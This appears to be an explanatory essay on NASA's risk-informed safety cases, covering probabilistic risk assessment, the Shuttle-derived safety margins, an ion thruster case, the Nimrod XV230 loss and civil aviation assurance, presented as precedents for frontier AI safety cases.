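# NASA's risk-informed safety cases and aerospace assurance as precedents for AI safety cases

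## Safety cases, risk assessment and NASA's handbook

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system will be safe enough when people use it for a stated purpose and in stated conditions. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security or mission success. British law has long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. NASA combined the idea with numerical estimates of risk in its *System Safety Handbook*, published in two volumes in 2011 and 2014, and called the result a risk-informed safety case (RISC). Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute have since proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable in existence, and they draw on aerospace as a precedent.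 How well that precedent applies to AI depends on what each step of NASA's method requires.

### Arguments and rules

The older way to regulate a dangerous machine is to set rules, such as the number of backup valves or the tests to run, and certify any developer who meets them all. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Certification*, notes that such standards usually specify only the evidence a developer must produce and leave implicit the claims it should support. In his example, a standard may require a high score on a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic, but a reader cannot tell whether the score is meant to show good testing or good requirements. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, drafting a standard amounts to building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but the drafters generally do not record it. In a safety case proper,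 the developer must write down and defend the argument that one particular system is safe.

Prescriptive rules work well where systems are alike. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson draws on a decade as a British offshore regulator to contrast American nuclear submarines, which come in a few classes and have a single operator, with oil platforms, which differ in design and belong to many companies. Prescriptive rules suit the submarines, but new spacecraft look more like the platforms. In practice, regulators combine prescriptive rules with safety cases, as offshore law in Britain and Australia does.

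Volume 2 of the handbook (NASA, 2014) defines a safety case in similar terms. The argument and evidence must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and the conclusion must be that the system "is or will be adequately safe" in its intended use and surroundings. The wording is almost unchanged from Def Stan 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's safety standard for military systems, except that the British case is that the system "is safe". Adding "will be" allows a developer to argue for the safety of a spacecraft that exists only as a design, and adding "adequately" makes it necessary to explain how safe is adequate.

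### Probabilistic risk assessment

The numerical part of NASA's method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the chance of a loss by listing accident scenarios and combining their probabilities. In an invented example, a rocket stage's fuel line leaks on one flight in 100, and the valve that should then shut the line fails one time in 50. The chance of a leak and a failed valve on the same flight is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The same loss can also result from a controller fault that gets past its backup (0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001) or a structural crack that has no safeguard (0.0001). The three scenarios add up to 0.0004, or one loss in 2,500 flights. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total if two scenarios can occur on the same flight, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

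Other errors matter a good deal, such as wrongly assuming that the leak and the valve failure are independent. The multiplication is valid only if the valve fails one time in 50 when there is a leak. If escaping fuel freezes the valve half the time, the first scenario alone has a probability of 0.005, or one in 200, which far exceeds the rest. Critics writing in Communications of the ACM argue that software makes this kind of mistake hard to avoid, because it links components in unexpected ways, so they don't fail independently.

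A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) adds up the risk from listed scenarios, so its total omits any scenario that nobody listed. In *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) accept that these scenario sets are inherently incomplete. They write that the missing scenarios typically involve organisational failings or complex interactions that have little to do with how the designers meant the parts to work together. They cite both Space Shuttle disasters: Challenger, where hot gas escaped past a seal and struck the external fuel tank, and Columbia, where insulating foam from the tank punctured the wing. They class both as underappreciated risks, which engineers had identified but underestimated, as distinct from unknown risks, which nobody had identified. A PRA total therefore covers only the known risks, those that analysts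 have both identified and estimated correctly. To compensate, NASA holds the total to a stricter limit than the loss rate it is willing to tolerate, with a margin based on the record of earlier vehicles.

In November 2009 NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held a workshop on why decision-makers distrust PRA while a system is still being designed. *PRA In Design*, by Youngblood, Dezfuli and Siu, reports that some early PRAs had missed design flaws that other methods caught. One participant objected to treating such a PRA as a forecast, because it gives the probability of loss on the condition that every component performs as assumed. The participant thought it was better used to tell builders what performance they have to deliver. NASA later wrote a version of this into the handbook, which requires the builder to list the items the analysis relies on, including procedures and management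 practices, and look after them accordingly.

### Why NASA wanted a new approach

Since 1969 the main reference for system safety had been MIL-STD-882, a US Department of Defense standard under which engineers identify hazards and control them individually. A hazard that destroys one vehicle in 10,000 flights may look tolerable by itself, but a hundred such hazards together would destroy about one in 100. NASA wanted its managers to see the total risk and know which hazards contributed most to it. Hazard analyses, studies of component failure and PRAs were also scattered, and could leave gaps or duplicate work. In September 2013 NASA asked the members of its System Safety Steering Group where practice most needed to improve. Common answers included better integration of these disciplines, more effective analysis of interactions between systems, and better discussion of safety findings in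 project meetings.

Private firms were meanwhile taking over the transport of cargo and crew to low Earth orbit. NASA did not want to dictate their designs, so it needed a way to state the safety it expected and check that a firm had delivered it. In the foreword to volume 2, Frank Groen, then a director in NASA's safety office, adds that clear responsibilities matter more where NASA is less able to rely on a wide range of experts to raise concerns.

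Homayoon Dezfuli, NASA's System Safety Fellow, managed the writing of volume 2. His co-authors were Allan Benjamin, Christopher Everett, Martin Feather, Peter Rutledge, Dev Sen and Robert Youngblood, who came from consultancies, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Idaho National Laboratory. Volume 1 (NASA, 2011) presents the general framework for breaking safety down into a hierarchy of objectives, turning these into claims, and planning the work that will supply evidence for them. Volume 2, due in 2012 and finished in November 2014, gives guidance on setting requirements, analysing the system, writing the case and evaluating it, with worked examples that include the Shuttle and an ion thruster.

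The whole handbook is guidance, and an official may accept or reject the risk of any system whether or not anyone followed it. Dezfuli and his co-authors described volume 2 as a vision of how system safety should work "perhaps ten years from now", which NASA would approach gradually and through pilot projects. They expected the method to cost about one percent of a system's life-cycle cost, but said NASA would need experience with it to know the actual figure.

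### Adequate safety

NASA considers a system adequately safe if it passes two tests. First, it must meet a minimum tolerable level of safety, usually expressed as a maximum probability of some catastrophe such as the death of the crew. This limit can tighten over time. The safety threshold is the highest tolerable probability of loss when a system first operates, and the safety goal is the lower probability that NASA expects once the system is mature. Second, the system must be as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP), which means that any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice of performance, time or money. British safety law contains a very similar principle. Dezfuli and colleagues justify ASARP on the grounds that accepting a given level of safety is ethically problematic if one could easily do better.

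The tests are independent, so a system can pass or fail them in four combinations. Suppose NASA will tolerate one loss in 1,000 flights, and the invented rocket stage, with every risk counted, would suffer one in 2,000. If no affordable change would improve it, the stage is adequately safe. If a cheap second valve would cut the risk and the builder has not fitted one, the stage meets the minimum but fails the ASARP test, and NASA regards it as sub-optimally safe. Suppose instead that the stage would suffer one loss in 500. If the cheap valve is still missing, the stage fails both tests and is unsafe as designed, and the valve may or may not bring it within the limit. If the builder has done everything practicable and any further improvement would make the stage too heavy to fly, NASA describes it as inherently unsafe, meaning that the fault lies in the type of system and no reasonable redesign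 will fix it.

The ASARP test compares a system only with alternatives that somebody has identified, so a builder who considers few alternatives will pass it easily. Dezfuli and colleagues concede that the test has no sharp boundaries and that applying it takes engineering and management judgement. NASA therefore also asks for evidence about the process, such as evidence that the builder considered a comprehensive set of good practices before choosing a design.

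### Who argues and who decides

NASA divides the work between a provider and an acquirer. The provider, which may be a contractor or another part of NASA, builds the system and writes the safety case. The acquirer, always a NASA organisation in the handbook, sets the safety requirements, judges the case and accepts the risk, including the risk that the system is less safe than the analysis indicates. A provider that hires a subcontractor becomes an acquirer itself, with the same duty to judge what it receives.

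The acquirer has an independent team evaluate the case. The team, which includes subject experts and people who know the system well, examines the evidence for each claim, looks for flaws and rates the whole case acceptable or unacceptable. NASA insists that the case and its evaluation should inform officials' decision but not dictate it, and the handbook contains no guidance on accepting risk. An official may therefore refuse a system with a good case or fly one with a poor case, though if a system flies with a poor case, there will be a written record of the flaws the evaluators found. The provider updates the case for each major review, and a budget cut or a technical setback can invalidate a previously valid argument.

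### The charge of confirmation bias

People who set out to show that something is true tend to notice the evidence in favour, and engineers writing a safety case set out to show that a system is safe. The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. NASA discusses this problem in volume 2, quoting her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Leveson fears a paper exercise that "repeats what the engineers are most likely to have already considered". Such a safety case would omit the most important dangers and give its readers false confidence.

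Her complaint goes beyond bias. In the system-safety mailing list thread *Measurement + Control*, Squair (2013) reproduces an email in which she writes that the goal of safety engineering is to design safe systems, and that showing afterwards that a system is safe is at best an add-on. "Engineering is not about making 'arguments'," she concludes. Squair, an Australian engineer, agrees and adds that rare, extreme events dominate safety while nearly all the available data come from ordinary days, so it is easy to fit a reassuring story to them. He also says that any issue left out of the case drops out of consideration.

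In NASA's risk-informed safety case, the provider must first try to discover the ways the system could fail, and only then argue that it is safe despite them. The finished case must support the claims that the system is adequately safe and that the provider has identified, rigorously analysed and dealt with every credible scenario that could lead to a significant risk of failure.

This improves on a bare argument for safety because a sceptic can refute a claim in the case by finding one serious scenario missing from the list. But the provider would like to believe that it has found all the credible scenarios, and the engineers who search for failures are the ones who designed the system. They may well list what they had already considered, which was Leveson's point. NASA describes this part of the case as deductive, which is a strong word for a claim of completeness, given that Dezfuli and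 his co-authors hold such lists to be inherently incomplete. The margin for unknown and underappreciated risks is arguably the better protection, because NASA bases its size on the failure history of earlier vehicles and not on how hard the provider looked.

The rest of the work of countering bias falls to outsiders. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson about bias and says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much weight on rigorous challenge. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York who took part in the same email exchange, thinks that writing down one's reasons for believing a system safe helps to combat bias, but that good practice also needs a somewhat adversarial outsider. There is a slight tension in NASA's position, because it asks evaluators to search the case for flaws but also wants the provider and acquirer to cooperate towards a common goal and negotiate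 the requirements. The evaluators also work for the acquirer, which has an interest in seeing the mission fly.

NASA's approach is less open to the criticism that safety cases come too late to affect the design, because the provider starts the case early and revises it as the design changes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject as false the premise that developers only ever produce safety cases at the end, though they consider confirmation bias a credible criticism. Rae is less comfortable, admitting that the defence "that's not proper use of safety cases" weakens every time someone writes a safety case in retrospect.

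There is little data to settle the matter. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there are few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, partly because major accidents are rare and partly because it is hard to separate the effect of the safety case from everything else a company does. He points to a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore regime had improved the way companies identify hazards. Some of the companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before. This mildly supports NASA's idea that an obligation to search for dangers will uncover them, but the review covered perceived benefits in another industry.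 NASA had not yet run its own pilots when it published its answer to Leveson.

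## NASA's worked examples: a loss limit from Shuttle data and a case for an ion thruster

### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

Volume 2 of NASA's handbook has a worked example on how large a margin to leave for risks that a PRA misses. It starts with past estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle crew on a given flight. In 1982 the consultancy J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to estimate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, of the firm SERA, relied more on failure data and estimated about one in 35. NASA's first in-house PRA of the Shuttle, in 1995, gave one in 131, though it covered only the propulsion elements and three of the orbiter's systems. An unpublished analysis in 1998 gave one in 234. Full models came only after the Columbia accident, and their results ranged from one in 61 to one in 90.

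In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Hamlin, an analyst at NASA's Johnson Space Center, used the latest Shuttle PRA, which incorporated the lessons of both accidents, to calculate what the risk had really been at important points in the programme. The risk on the first flight was one in 12. It hardly improved over the next two dozen flights, then fell in steps as engineers fixed particular faults. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%, and a change to the nose caps of the boosters, which reduced the danger from debris, cut it by a further 53%. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, more foam struck the orbiter and the risk rose by about 80%. Overall, the risk fell almost tenfold over 30 years.

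Measuring how much risk a PRA would have missed also requires the figure a detailed PRA would have given at the time, and nobody had made one. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) reconstructed that figure in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios for the first flight and substituted the much lower present-day values for the two probabilities that the accidents had shown to be high, those of debris strikes during ascent and solid rocket motor failure. The total fell from one in 12 to one in 42, so the actual risk was about 3.5 times the known risk. By the same method, it was about five times the known risk before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th.

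These ratios are rough because the present-day values describe hardware that engineers had already improved. They are only a stand-in for what an analyst in 1981 would have believed, and the Wiggins estimate suggests that some analysts would have been far more optimistic. Dezfuli and colleagues, citing Hamlin's study, estimate that the unknown and underappreciated risk is initially at least three times the known risk, which makes the total at least four times the known risk.

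### The safety performance factor

NASA calls this ratio the safety performance factor. It is the probability of loss from all risks divided by the probability of loss from known risks, before the first flight. With a factor of 5, the unknown and underappreciated risks together are four times as large as the known ones.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same ratio in other records. For launch vehicles, they compared the failure rate in early flights with the rate much later, when most surprises had already happened. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a hurry early in the Cold War, about 3 for the American Atlas, and close to 1 for Delta. Delta descended from the Thor rocket, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and Delta's designers replaced Thor's unreliable parts before the new rocket flew. Nuclear power gave similar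 numbers. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern full-scale PRA, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three have occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. Two of them came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the prediction.

NASA turned this evidence into a table of suggested factors:

| Factor | Kind of system | Main evidence |
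|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 2 | New system, no significantly new technology; at most mild time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 3 | New technology; moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights |
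| About 3 | New technology; significant time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if the improvements made after Columbia had been in place |
| About 5 | New technology; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights; nuclear reactors; studies of human error |
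| About 10 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

The Shuttle has a factor of 5 as NASA actually ran it and a factor of 3 as NASA might have run it. The factor therefore depends on the organisation as much as on the hardware, and a provider can in principle qualify for a smaller margin by managing the project better. But if changes in management undermine the basis for the margin, NASA expects the acquirer to reconsider the requirement.

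A ratio between known and unknown risks is convenient, and there is also an argument for using one. After an accident, engineers usually make changes that protect against more than the fault that caused it. After the loss of Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same inspections could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. If fixes are general in this way, known and unknown risks fall together and the ratio is meaningful. Benjamin and colleagues concede that the argument fails when a fix is narrow.

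There is little evidence for individual rows of the table. The factor of 10 is based mainly on a single family of rockets, and the table cites Delta for a factor of 2, although the underlying study put Delta's ratio nearer 1. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data come from spaceflight. The factors also assume a thorough PRA, and NASA rules out using them where analysts have knowingly omitted important sources of risk from the total.

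### Calculating the limit

NASA then works out a limit for a new crewed vehicle flying to low Earth orbit. It starts from the Shuttle's known risk on early flights, which it rounds to 0.02, or one loss in 50. Multiplying by a safety performance factor of 2 allows for the risks that a PRA would miss and gives 0.04. Future crewed vehicles must also carry an abort system, which pulls the crew away from a failing rocket. A study at NASA's Ames Research Center calculated that on the Ares I rocket such a system would save the crew in about 80% of the ascent accidents that ended the mission, leaving a fifth of the risk. The safety threshold is therefore

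0.02 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or one crew lost in 125 flights. This applies to the total risk. To get the limit on known risk, which the PRA result must meet, NASA divides by the safety performance factor:

0.008 / 2 = 0.004.

In the records that NASA studied, the known risk roughly halved as a vehicle matured, and total risk levelled off after 100 to 150 flights. NASA assumes that by then flight experience will have exposed the significant unknown risks and engineers will have dealt with them. It therefore sets the safety goal at 0.002 (one crew lost in 500 flights), half the initial limit of 0.004. The limit falls exponentially from the first flight to the 125th. After N flights it is 0.004 × e^(−0.0055N), which gives about 0.003 after 50 flights. The provider has to show that its known risk is within the limit, and Dezfuli and colleagues make the organisation that imposes the limit responsible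 for showing that the limit is right.

Some of the steps are open to question. The imagined project has moderate time pressure, new technology and managers who put safety first. No row of the table matches that exactly, but the nearest ones suggest a factor of 3. This would raise the threshold to 0.012 but leave the limit on known risk at 0.004, because NASA multiplies by the factor to get the threshold and then divides by it again. In this example, the limit is the Shuttle's known risk, reduced to account for the abort system. The factor affects the limit only when NASA sets the threshold on some other basis. For instance, if the total risk must stay below 0.01, the known risk must stay below 0.002 with a factor of 5, or below 0.005 with a factor of 2.

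The allowance for the abort system also looks generous. The system can't help with accidents in orbit or during re-entry, which NASA puts at 23% of the Shuttle's known risk. NASA considers the effect negligible and calculates that it raises the remaining share of the risk only from 0.2 to 0.24. But it applies the 23% to the risk that remains after the abort system's reduction. If 23% of the original risk is unaffected and the system removes 80% of the rest, the remaining share is 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 0.38, and the achievable threshold is about 0.015 instead of 0.008.

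The smooth decline is also an idealisation. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk did not follow the usual pattern of steady improvement with each flight, and that large improvements came only after events such as the two accidents showed where the risk lay. A vehicle's limit could tighten steadily over dozens of flights while its actual risk stayed the same. The Shuttle flew only 135 missions, so many vehicles will retire before they reach maturity in NASA's sense.

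NASA says that the example illustrates "a method and manner of thinking", and it does not defend the particular numbers. It says that other ways of selecting and reading the data may be equally valid, and that the differences between them give information about how uncertain the margin is.

### A safety case for an ion thruster

A safety case must address more than the limit on known risk. NASA illustrates the argument and evidence with an ion thruster, an engine that propels a spacecraft by accelerating charged atoms through electrified grids. These engines must run for tens of thousands of hours on deep-space missions, and they can wear out in several complicated ways. Engineers usually run one thruster for the required time plus a margin, but a single test provides little evidence about the probability of failure.

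The engine is a real type, but the data are hypothetical. The mission lasts ten years. The provider has run 65 tests of the complete thruster, each lasting two to five years, with no failures and no sign of deterioration. Thrusters of various kinds have operated in microgravity, in a vacuum and under high radiation, but never in all three at once. Past missions suggest that the spacecraft has about a 10% chance of meeting conditions harsher than it was designed for.

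The top claim is that the propulsion system, as designed, is adequately protected against wearing out. The provider divides this into narrower claims until it reaches 17 base claims, each supported directly by evidence. NASA distinguishes direct evidence, such as test results and failure rates, from supporting evidence, such as the analysts' qualifications, which gives a reason to trust the direct evidence.

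One branch of the argument concerns the neutraliser, which emits electrons to balance the charge of the exhaust. Its small opening can clog, but the provider claims that this is very unlikely. The first base claim, supported by a literature search, is that clogging happens only during long periods at low temperature. The second, supported by an analysis of the planned thrust, is that the engine will run hard enough to stay hot for the first 2,500 days. Later in the mission the engine will run at lower power, but an electric current will keep the neutraliser warm, as an inspection of the design confirms. The reasoning is easy to follow and to attack, since one good report of clogging at high temperature would invalidate it.

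Another base claim is that there is a probability below 0.01 that erosion of one of the grids will let electrons stream back into the engine. No test produced this failure, and a physical model, run many times with varying inputs, gave a probability below 0.01 over the mission. Engineers had validated the model for conditions in ground tests, so it remains uncertain how well it describes years of operation in space.

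The most important statistical evidence supports the base claim that the known risk of wearout is within the required limit. None of the 65 thrusters failed, so the analysts had no failure times and could only work out how late failures would have to begin for every test to end without one. They made the pessimistic assumption that the chance of failure rises steeply with age, and concluded with 80% confidence that wearout would not occur before the end of the mission. No test had lasted more than half as long as the mission, so this conclusion depends on the assumed pattern of ageing. The method had worked for many kinds of hardware, but nobody had validated it for ion thrusters. The provider also cites a panel of experts, who judged the chance of exceeding the limit to be below 10%.

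### Ranking the gaps in the evidence

The acquirer's evaluators look for assurance deficits, meaning gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in a claim. They rank each deficit from 1 to 5 according to how much confidence the evidence still justifies, and rank each base claim from 1 to 5 according to how much confidence in the top claim would suffer if the base claim were false. NASA suggests these ranges for an important mission:

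| Rank | Assurance deficit: confidence that the evidence justifies the base claim | Importance: loss of confidence in the top claim if the base claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95–100% | Under 5% |
| 2 | 85–95% | 5–15% |
| 3 | 65–85% | 15–35% |
| 4 | 35–65% | 35–65% |
| 5 | 0–35% | Over 65% |

The acquirer may choose other ranges, and NASA calls the rankings unavoidably subjective. Together, the rankings show where more evidence would be worth having. A moderate gap in the evidence for a vital claim could justify another year of tests, even though a larger gap may not matter if the claim is trivial.

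The thruster example includes only the deficit ranks. The evaluators identify 15 possible sources of deficit and give two rank 1, seven rank 2, five rank 3 and one rank 4. They are satisfied with the analysts' qualifications and the correctness of their software, which get rank 1. The untested combination of microgravity, vacuum and radiation gets rank 3, as does the lack of any failure data to validate the models against. The possibility that the tests were too short gets rank 2, because the statistical analysis puts the likelihood of a late wearout failure below 20%. On the sample scale, 80% confidence would be rank 3, so the evaluators presumably gave the analysts credit for their pessimistic assumptions.

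The spare thrusters receive the worst rank, 4. The design did include two more thrusters than the mission needed, and the provider claimed this made it robust. But all the thrusters run throughout the mission and sit close together, so the spares wear out along with the rest.

### Combining the judgements

NASA considers four formulas for calculating confidence in the top claim from confidence in the base claims, and recommends none of them as a general method. Their defects are easy to see if the evaluators are, say, 95% confident in each of 17 base claims.

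Multiplying the 17 figures gives about 42%. The result is correct only if the claims are statistically independent, and in a real safety case they are not. NASA gives the example of two claims, that quality control is effective and that control of design changes is effective. Both depend on the same senior managers and culture, so if one is false the other probably is too.

A weighted average gives 95%, but it can hide low confidence in an essential claim. If all the claims had equal weight and confidence in one fell to 10%, the average would still be 90%, even if the system could not be safe unless that claim were true. An average is a reasonable approximation only where no single claim is essential.

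Taking the lowest figure solves this problem, because the doubtful claim then determines the result. NASA points out that the minimum, which people often think of as a cautious lower bound, can be too high because it ignores the chance that some other claim is false for a separate reason. If 17 independent and essential claims are each at 95%, the minimum is 95%, but the right answer is 42%.

The remaining formula raises each figure to a power before multiplying. A power of 1 is right for independent claims, and smaller powers allow for overlap. If every power is 1/17, the result is 95% again. In this case the formula can yield anything from 42% to 95%, depending on the powers, and nobody knows how to choose them in advance.

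NASA does allow multiplication within a single base claim, where it regards the components as independent. Evaluators can multiply their confidence that the data and models are credible, their confidence that these apply to the system, and the probability that the result holds if both are true. For the case as a whole, NASA relies on expert judgement. Each expert gives a rough personal figure for the top claim and defends it by citing the rankings.

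In the thruster example, two experts are about 90% confident that the thrusters will last. They think the cautious analyses, large design margins and many tests on similar hardware make up for the lack of validation in real conditions. The third expert is only about 50% confident. He wants data on the thrusters under maximum stress, thinks some of the spares should stay switched off until needed, and objects that nobody has looked at wearout in military fighter aircraft for clues about unexpected failures.

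The average of the three figures is 77%. Another common practice is to drop the highest and lowest figures before averaging, which here would leave 90% and eliminate the objection. NASA mentions both practices but advises a deeply divided team to try to agree on what would make all its members confident. The evaluators therefore ask the provider to test the thrusters beyond their design conditions, study whether spares could be kept idle and apart from the active thrusters, and find out whether the aircraft data are relevant. The example ends before the provider responds, and no final rating is given.

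This is a sensible use of disagreement, since the team responded to a difference of 40 percentage points by asking for three pieces of work. The outcome also depends heavily on which experts are consulted. Without the third expert, the team would have reported 90% and might well have asked for no further work.

### Unknown physics

The margin derived from Shuttle data assumes that past experience is a rough guide to the size of unknown risks. NASA thinks this is reasonable for risks that come mainly from organisation and management, such as those caused by a rushed schedule, but not for risks that come from the physics, because the size of unknown and underappreciated risks of that kind is "basically unpredictable". For these, NASA recommends physical margins, such as thicker materials or a narrower range of temperatures, and independent backups.

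Its example is the growth of tin whiskers, tiny metal filaments that can cause short circuits. In the early 2000s, they destroyed control processors on satellites as little as four years into a planned 15-year life. Engineers had long known about tin whiskers, but not that microgravity and vacuum made the growth worse, which they could not have learned from experience on Earth. A thicker coating on the solder, smaller temperature swings or a spare processor on standby might have saved the satellites even if nobody had predicted how fast the whiskers would grow.

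The provider's case for the thruster follows this advice only in part. The provider argues that the margins are adequate partly because they are consistent with the rate of unexpected failures in other systems, which is the kind of inference NASA distrusts here. NASA suggests keeping the operating temperature within a narrower range, strengthening the grid, and adding standby thrusters that are physically separate from the active ones. The first two changes guard against known forms of wear that engineers may have underestimated, while the standby thrusters would also help against forms that nobody has thought of.

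## Aerospace safety cases in use: the Nimrod, civil aviation and NASA since 2014

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet 18 months earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

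The fire started where fuel met a duct that carried air at about 400 degrees through the bottom of the fuselage. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The danger had built up in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The crew could not reach the bay where the fire started, and it had no fire-suppression system.

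The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

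Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read them carefully. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

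The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so nearly everyone involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. They did not change their minds when a duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also held that the ministry's effort to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20% in five years had drawn attention away from airworthiness.

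In NASA's terms, a fire from the duct was an underappreciated risk rather than an unknown one. The search for hazards had identified H73, but nobody then analysed it properly.

### What independent evaluators could have caught

Evaluators working as NASA recommends would almost certainly have noticed how many of the Nimrod's hazards were open just by reading BAE Systems' reports. They would also have asked why H73 was tolerable. The project team would have struggled to answer, because fuel pipes were close to a very hot duct and there was no means of putting out a fire. Team members who knew the aircraft well could have pointed to its history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

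It is less certain that evaluators would have identified an overflow during refuelling as the likely source of fuel, since some of the evidence for it emerged only after the accident. But making the duct safe would probably have protected the aircraft wherever the fuel came from.

The Nimrod already had an independent adviser, but a rule requiring independent evaluation does little good if the evaluators don't read the case. NASA's ranking of the gaps in the evidence makes that failure harder to hide, though a careless team could still fill in the numbers. NASA's division of roles would also have helped. As the customer, the project team should have judged the case, but it wrote the last part itself and so accepted its own assessment of H73.

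### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to direct attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short and easy to understand, the effort put into them should be proportionate to the danger, and front-line maintainers and operators should have a major part in writing them. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. NASA's requirement that the provider first search for failures partly meets this aim.

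Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed services or their regulator to write the cases, rather than industry. NASA does the opposite when it buys a service from a company and expects the company to make the case. Haddon-Cave objected that outside consultants often knew little about operating or maintaining the aircraft. This matters less for a new spacecraft, which its builder knows better than anyone. He also complained that safety cases tend to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wants, and this applies just as much to a company hoping to sell flights to NASA. If a regulator writes the case, though, somebody else needs to challenge it.

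Many of these complaints were old. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 had heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave noted in a December 2009 statement that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. A new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), started work on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel, which later reviewed its progress. Ministry of Defence guidance still uses the term "Safety Case" rather than the proposed new name, and keeps the old definition.

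### Civil aviation

Aviation relies only partly on safety cases. Regulators certify airliners mainly against detailed standards. The standard for software, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs. One requires the developer to ensure that every high-level requirement is accurate and unambiguous. Like other prescriptive standards, DO-178C does not state the argument behind its objectives.

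Civil aviation still has a very good safety record. Rushby (2016) knew of no aircraft incident caused by mistakes in implementing software, though several had resulted from faults in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software likewise met its specification, but the specification allowed one faulty sensor to make the software push the nose down repeatedly. DO-178C mostly covers whether software meets its requirements, and engineers use separate guidelines to decide what those requirements should be. An explicit safety argument might be most useful when they are making that decision, because someone would have to explain why an aircraft that meets the specification is safe.

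According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report for NASA, an explicit argument can in principle fit a particular system more closely than a standard can, and be easier to adapt to new techniques. This matters for autonomous aircraft and other technologies that the drafters of a standard did not foresee. But civil aviation's safety record is so good that regulators have reason to find out why the present methods work before replacing them. Researchers have been reconstructing the argument implicit in DO-178C for this purpose.

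Explicit safety cases are more common in air traffic services. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment and the Production of Safety Cases* (2010) describes a seven-step process for assessing and reducing risk that runs from the first feasibility study until the system goes out of service. Two control centres may use the same radar but differ in airspace, procedures and staff, so certifying the radar would not show that either service is safe. British drone operators have also had to submit safety cases for some riskier flights, where the danger depends heavily on where and how the drone flies.

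The safety of airliners is therefore poor evidence that safety cases work, because it is due much more to prescriptive standards, long operating experience and accident investigation.

### Do safety cases work?

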